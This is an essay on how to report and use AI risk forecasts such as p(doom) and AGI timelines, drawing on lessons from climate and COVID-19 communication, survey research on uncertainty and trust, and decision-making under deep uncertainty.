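Climate scientists and epidemiologists have spent years publishing numbers that people misread, and AI forecasters now get a lot of advice based on that experience. Each lesson should apply to AI figures only if the reason it worked before still holds. Averaging many models worked well for forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths because the models made partly different mistakes and new data soon exposed them. Averaging will work for p(doom) only if AI forecasters' mistakes differ too.

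### Keeping the details with the number

The simplest lesson is to report a figure with its condition, date, definition and method. This was good advice for RCP8.5 and Report 9 because their numbers depended heavily on assumptions that most readers never saw. AI figures depend at least as much on their assumptions, and also on their definitions. In the 2023 researcher survey, the date for machines that could do every task was 69 years earlier than for machines that could do every occupation.

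AI figures also need a description of who gave them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before the event and 70% after it. These people had chosen to attend, and the question was about what would happen if nobody impeded AI development. A headline such as "Harvard survey puts risk of AI catastrophe at 70%" would give the correct number but leave out both facts.

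### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out ranges for fear of losing people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the single figure and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 3.51 with the vague sentence.

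Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by only 0.03 with a range and 0.21 with a vague statement. People's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article trusted the unemployment rate about equally with and without a range. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did little to make people see it as uncertain, so "an estimated 5% chance of extinction" is probably no improvement on "a 5% chance".

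All of these were facts about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested projections. They showed 2,309 British people figures for current or future COVID-19 deaths. Ranges again made little difference to trust, and vague statements again did it more harm. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which ranges made 25–49% of participants think a source more honest or competent, and 8–20% think it less so.

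AI Impacts concludes in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues that it is fine to give the public uncertainty in numbers. This is probably right for a timeline date with a range of years, but it is less certain for p(doom), because the ranges are wider than any in the experiments. The widest range tested was a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, where the top is almost 13 times the bottom. Even the middle half of the AI experts' p(doom) estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of 48.

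Most of the doubt about p(doom) concerns the evidence behind the number. Kerr and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty, and their experiments did not test it. Telling readers that an estimate is only a personal judgement may well lower their trust in it, but that would be reasonable given how little evidence supports the number.

A related experiment on AI figures varied the date instead of the uncertainty. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a different date for the arrival of job-threatening AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth got no date. Only the people told 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs, perhaps because the other dates sounded less believable. Support for policies such as retraining hardly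 changed in any group. An early date given without a range therefore seems to affect the public less than one might expect. It is still unknown whether people would take 2030 more seriously as part of a range, though this would be fairly cheap to test.

### Three kinds of confidence

The IPCC rates the strength of the evidence for a finding separately from the finding's likelihood. It does this because two identical probabilities can call for different decisions when the evidence behind them differs in strength, which is as true of AI as of climate. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate.

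| | Climate sensitivity | COVID-19 fatality rate, March 2020 | Chance of human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | High, from three kinds of evidence | Moderate, from early cases in China | Low, mostly judgement |
| Range of reasonable opinion | About 2 to 5°C | About 0.4 to 1.4% | From far below 1% to 50% |
| Likely effect of new information | Small within a few years | Large within weeks | Probably small within a few years |

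The first part matters most when a government has to justify harming someone. In 2007, American intelligence analysts were almost certain that a building in the Syrian desert was a reactor for a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme. Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, told President Bush that he had only low confidence in this conclusion, and Bush decided not to bomb the site. If Bush had been given only a probability, however high, he would not have seen the gap in the evidence that mattered to him.

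To test whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 people at the US National War College short, imaginary scenarios about decisions such as a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the probability that the hostages were there and each of the three kinds of confidence. All four affected the answers, though answers to such scenarios can't show how much weight a real president would give to each. In a second experiment, untrained members of the public could also tell the three kinds of confidence apart.

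An adviser on AI could therefore tell a minister that the median estimate is 3%, that it rests on judgement, that informed people differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and that the next few years of research will probably not resolve the disagreement. Advisers are most likely to leave out the last point, which bears directly on whether to wait for more research before acting.

### Showing disagreement and changes of mind

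In 2007 the IPCC wrote that a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C could not be excluded. Some contributors thought such values very unlikely, while others thought nobody could put a firm probability on them. Governments could not see this disagreement in the agreed wording, and they might have wanted to know the reasons for it.

In 2011, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. When Obama asked why their estimates differed, Morell explained that the CIA's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had left him wary of circumstantial evidence. The reason for the disagreement was the most useful thing Obama learned, and an average of about 78% would have hidden it.

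This lesson applies even more strongly to AI because the disagreement is larger. Reporting each group's figures separately is especially important because a pooled figure depends on how many people from each group took part. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, adding more superforecasters would have lowered the overall median without anyone changing their mind.

Climate scientists also publish and explain their revisions, so readers can tell whether a figure changed because of new evidence or a new definition. For AI, a change in a forecast is most informative when the same people answer the same question again. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes monthly forecasts and had 339 experts at the time. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey to record how members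 had changed their minds. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, vary from round to round, so a change in its results may partly reflect who replied.

Tracking individuals also shows who changes their mind. At the Harvard event, 60% of the people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered theirs and none raised them. Reporting only the rise from 50% to 70% would have suggested that everybody had found the arguments convincing.

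### Rewriting "experts give a 5% chance of extinction"

This headline figure comes from the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. With its missing details restored, it could read:

In late 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a voluntary question about the long-term future. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question had no deadline and did not specify what regulation to assume. Nine in ten answers were between 0% and 70%. A differently worded question produced a median of 10%. The answers are personal judgements, and no tested model connects them to evidence.

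That is about 80 words, too long for a headline. "Half of AI researchers in survey see at least a 5% risk of human extinction or lasting loss of power" fits on one line and is still accurate. It reports what the researchers think, which is all the survey measured, and doesn't predict the future.

A policymaker can infer that worry about AI isn't limited to a few campaigners, since at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. They can also infer that the field has no agreed estimate, so anyone who claims to speak for "the experts" on the size of the risk is relying on some experts over others.

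Readers can't infer from the survey's 5% figure that the risk is 5%, because the figure is only the middle of a very wide spread of opinions. They also can't infer anything about the next ten years. The question covered outcomes in which people survive as well as ones in which they die, and the survey doesn't show how respondents divided their 5% between the two. Multiplying 5% by the world's 8 billion people therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of 400 million expected deaths for a cost-benefit analysis. Nor can readers use the figure to judge whether a particular law would help, since respondents made their own assumptions about what governments would do.

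### Policies that suit more than one future

A policymaker can still ask which policies would be worthwhile at both 0.4% and 10%. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) reviews methods that climate planners have developed for this kind of problem. The usual approach, which its critics call "predict-then-act", is to agree on a forecast and then pick the best policy for it. This encourages advisers to sound surer than they are, because the policy depends on the forecast. The alternative is to test each policy against many possible futures, look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, and plan to adjust it as evidence arrives. People who disagree about the forecast can then still agree on a policy.

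The US government used such a method with seven states that share the Colorado River, and flood planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands have used another. An invented example shows how the reasoning might work for AI. The numbers are losses in billions of dollars:

| Policy | If AI stays controllable | If AI becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Require outside testing and better security | 5 | 40 |
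| Halt development | 50 | 10 |

If p is the probability that AI becomes dangerous, the expected losses are 100p for doing nothing, 5 + 35p for testing and 50 − 40p for a halt. Testing has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 8% and 60%, so a person who estimates 10% and a person who estimates 50% can support the same policy without first resolving their disagreement.

The method works less well for extinction, because once the possible loss is large enough, small differences between small probabilities again determine which option is best. If every loss in the last column is 100 times larger, testing is best only when p is between about 0.08% and 1.5%. Testing is still best at the superforecasters' 0.38%, but a halt is better at the AI experts' 3%.

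Planners for the Colorado River could also simulate how each plan would cope with a drought, but nobody can calculate how much outside testing would reduce the chance of losing control of AI, so the 40 in the table would be a guess. A plan that adjusts over time works only if the warning comes early enough and the earlier choice can be reversed. A city can raise a sea wall as the water rises, but a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

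The approach is still useful for finding measures that don't depend much on the forecast. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI who want societies to adapt to advanced AI as well as control who builds it. For instance, hospitals could keep their systems running through cyberattacks, whichever developer's model the attackers used. Climate campaigners once resisted adaptation because they saw it as giving up on prevention. Al Gore called it a kind of laziness in 1992, but he had changed his mind by 2008.

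### Waiting for agreement

There are serious arguments for waiting until experts agree before acting on an AI forecast. Agreement on the causes of global warming made it much harder for governments to dispute the science, and a policy based on a contested forecast may collapse when the forecast changes. Expensive restrictions also do harm if the danger turns out not to exist.

Waiting is sensible when good evidence is on its way and delay does little harm. Both were true of the Syrian reactor, which was still years from producing material for a bomb. But even on climate change, governments acted before the science was settled. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC first concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. With COVID-19, they had to act while cases were doubling every few days.

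Evidence on the overall risk from AI may not arrive in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on disagreement, answering even one of the best questions was expected to narrow the disagreement very little by 2030. Waiting makes more sense for narrow questions, such as whether a new training method makes models deceptive, because a few months of experiments may answer them.

### Campaigning on agreement

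Climate campaigners often told people that 97% of scientists agree, which was accurate and countered a common belief that scientists were divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. It warns that scepticism about AI risk could be catastrophic, and compares it to the scepticism about climate science that has delayed policy. If ignorance explains much of the disagreement, telling people what the better-informed believe would help.

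The 97% message worked as a summary because scientists agreed on a factual claim, that people are warming the planet, and had a great deal of evidence for it. The message didn't cover climate sensitivity, which they still disagreed about. AI experts don't agree as widely on whether AI threatens human survival. When The Conversation asked five of them, three said it doesn't. Five people are too few to represent a field, but it would be hard to find five climate scientists who split that way on the cause of global warming.

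The link between knowledge and worry could also arise because people who fear AI have more reason to study AI safety. At the Harvard event, self-described experts were the group that became less worried.

AI experts agree to some extent about priorities. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A campaign can fairly cite the statement as evidence of widespread concern, but not as support for a particular probability, because the statement doesn't contain one and people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both sign it.

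Agreement may not persuade many people. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate practitioner, argues that the climate movement relied too much on facts and fear, and too little on how warming affected people's lives. It also cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people were worried about job losses and 27% about AI that escapes human control. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, similarly argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, though they work for campaign and policy organisations and have an interest in promoting an alternative. Despite a common worry, stories about existential risk don't seem to distract people from AI's immediate harms, according to a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi that Nathalie Huber of the University of Zurich describes.

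### Two thousand opinions

Averaging forecasts has worked well in epidemiology. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast had less error than any of its individual models. If one model's forecast is too high and another's is too low, their average is likely to be closer to the truth than either.

The benefit depends on how far the forecasters' errors are independent. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as good as the average of

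n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 2,000 researchers and a correlation of 0, this is 2,000. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is about five, and surveying another 2,000 researchers would add almost nothing.

Nobody has measured how correlated the errors in p(doom) estimates are, because nobody knows the errors. But AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, and as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, averaging can't remove a bias that most of them share. Averaging didn't remove the shared bias in COVID-19 forecasts either. The average lagged behind rises and falls in deaths just as the individual models did, but epidemiologists could find this out within weeks by comparing the forecasts with recorded deaths.

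AI forecasters also have to decide which average to use. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 50% is about 25%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 2.2%. For COVID-19, researchers could try several methods and keep the one that scored best. They can do the same for forecasts of AI benchmarks, where averaging is probably worthwhile. But they can't use scores to choose between 25% and 2.2% as a summary of opinions about extinction.

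### Limits and deadlines

A numerical limit can be very effective. The Paris goals of 2°C and 1.5°C gave campaigners something to hold governments to, and scientists could convert them into a carbon budget. If the world can afford another 0.5°C of warming, for example, the IPCC's central figure of 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide leaves

0.5 / 0.45 ≈ 1.1 thousand billion tonnes.

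That budget gives only about an even chance of staying within the limit. At 0.63°C per thousand billion tonnes, the upper end of the likely range, the budget shrinks to 0.8 thousand billion tonnes. So even with good physics, the central figure isn't a safe limit, and a cautious government would plan for the smaller budget.

For AI, a median date is even less suitable as a deadline. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. A government that believed the survey and planned to have its safeguards ready in 2047 would accept a 50% chance of being too late. If it would accept only a 10% chance, its deadline would be 2027. A less capable system might also do great damage before either date, since no known level of ability separates safe AI from dangerous AI.

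Deadlines can also discredit the people who set them. Average warming exceeded 1.5°C over the whole of 2024, and campaigners who had presented that level as the point where catastrophe begins had to explain why cutting emissions was still worthwhile. People who campaign on AGI arriving in 2027 may face a similar problem in 2028 if it has not arrived. Deadlines are still useful for organising work, such as opening a testing laboratory by a certain month, as long as nobody mistakes them for the date when the danger begins.

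### When the disaster doesn't happen

When a predicted disaster turns out to be much milder, people often accuse the forecasters of alarmism. The accusation has some merit, because some projections are too high, and a forecaster who can always credit the response with preventing the disaster can never be proved wrong. The main fault in the Omicron projections for England was probably the assumption that the variant was as severe as Delta, and crediting the public's caution would have hidden that error.

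A mild outcome counts against a projection only if the projection's conditions held. Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths on the assumption that nobody would respond to the epidemic, so a lower toll doesn't by itself show that the projection was wrong. Climate scientists can check whether a model was wrong or conditions changed by correcting an old projection for the emissions that actually occurred. AI forecasters have no model to correct, so after a mild outcome, people who warned of the risk could say that the warnings worked, while skeptics could say that the risk was exaggerated.

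The response still affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose that a mild outcome is 95% likely if the danger was never real. If the danger was real, a mild outcome is 70% likely when people respond strongly and 20% likely when they do nothing. Someone who starts out undecided should put the chance that the danger was imaginary at 58% after a mild outcome with a strong response, and at 83% after a mild outcome with none. (The percentages are made up, but the direction isn't.)

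OpenAI provided a small real example in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. If it had never released the model, nobody would have known whether the caution was necessary. It released the full version that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. After that, the precaution could no longer explain the lack of harm, so the later months were a fairer test of the original fear.

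### Deciding on weak evidence

The opposite mistake is to dismiss AI figures because they fall short of climate science's standard. There are still good reasons for a high standard. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments that restrict what people do owe them a better justification than a guess, and Bush made a similar judgement about the Syrian reactor. Demanding better evidence also gives forecasters a reason to produce it.

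This standard suits decisions that can wait for better evidence. In autumn 2010, Obama asked the CIA to find out more about the compound in Pakistan. By the following spring the agency had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every extra week gave the people inside more time to discover they were being watched. The evidence was still circumstantial when he ordered the raid. It was weaker than in the Syrian case, and the analysts disagreed more, but waiting was no longer useful.

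When analysts disagree, officials may want to wait for more information even if waiting is unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked participants how far they agreed that decision makers should gather more information before acting. When analysts said that further investigation was unlikely to change their assessment, the average answer was 4.3 out of 7 if the analysts agreed with one another and 5.0 if they disagreed. Waiting may be sensible when analysts can use the time to debate their differences, but participants in the 2022 tournament argued for months and mostly kept their original views about AI.

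How strong the evidence needs to be also depends on how much harm the policy itself could do. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if the chance of extinction is tiny, so a government doesn't need to know whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. A long halt to AI development could deprive people of new medicines, so the case for it depends much more on which figure is closer. In both cases, a government that ignores the estimates still has to judge the risk. If it lets companies continue because the numbers are unreliable, it is relying on a judgement that the risk is low enough, and it should have to defend that judgement too.
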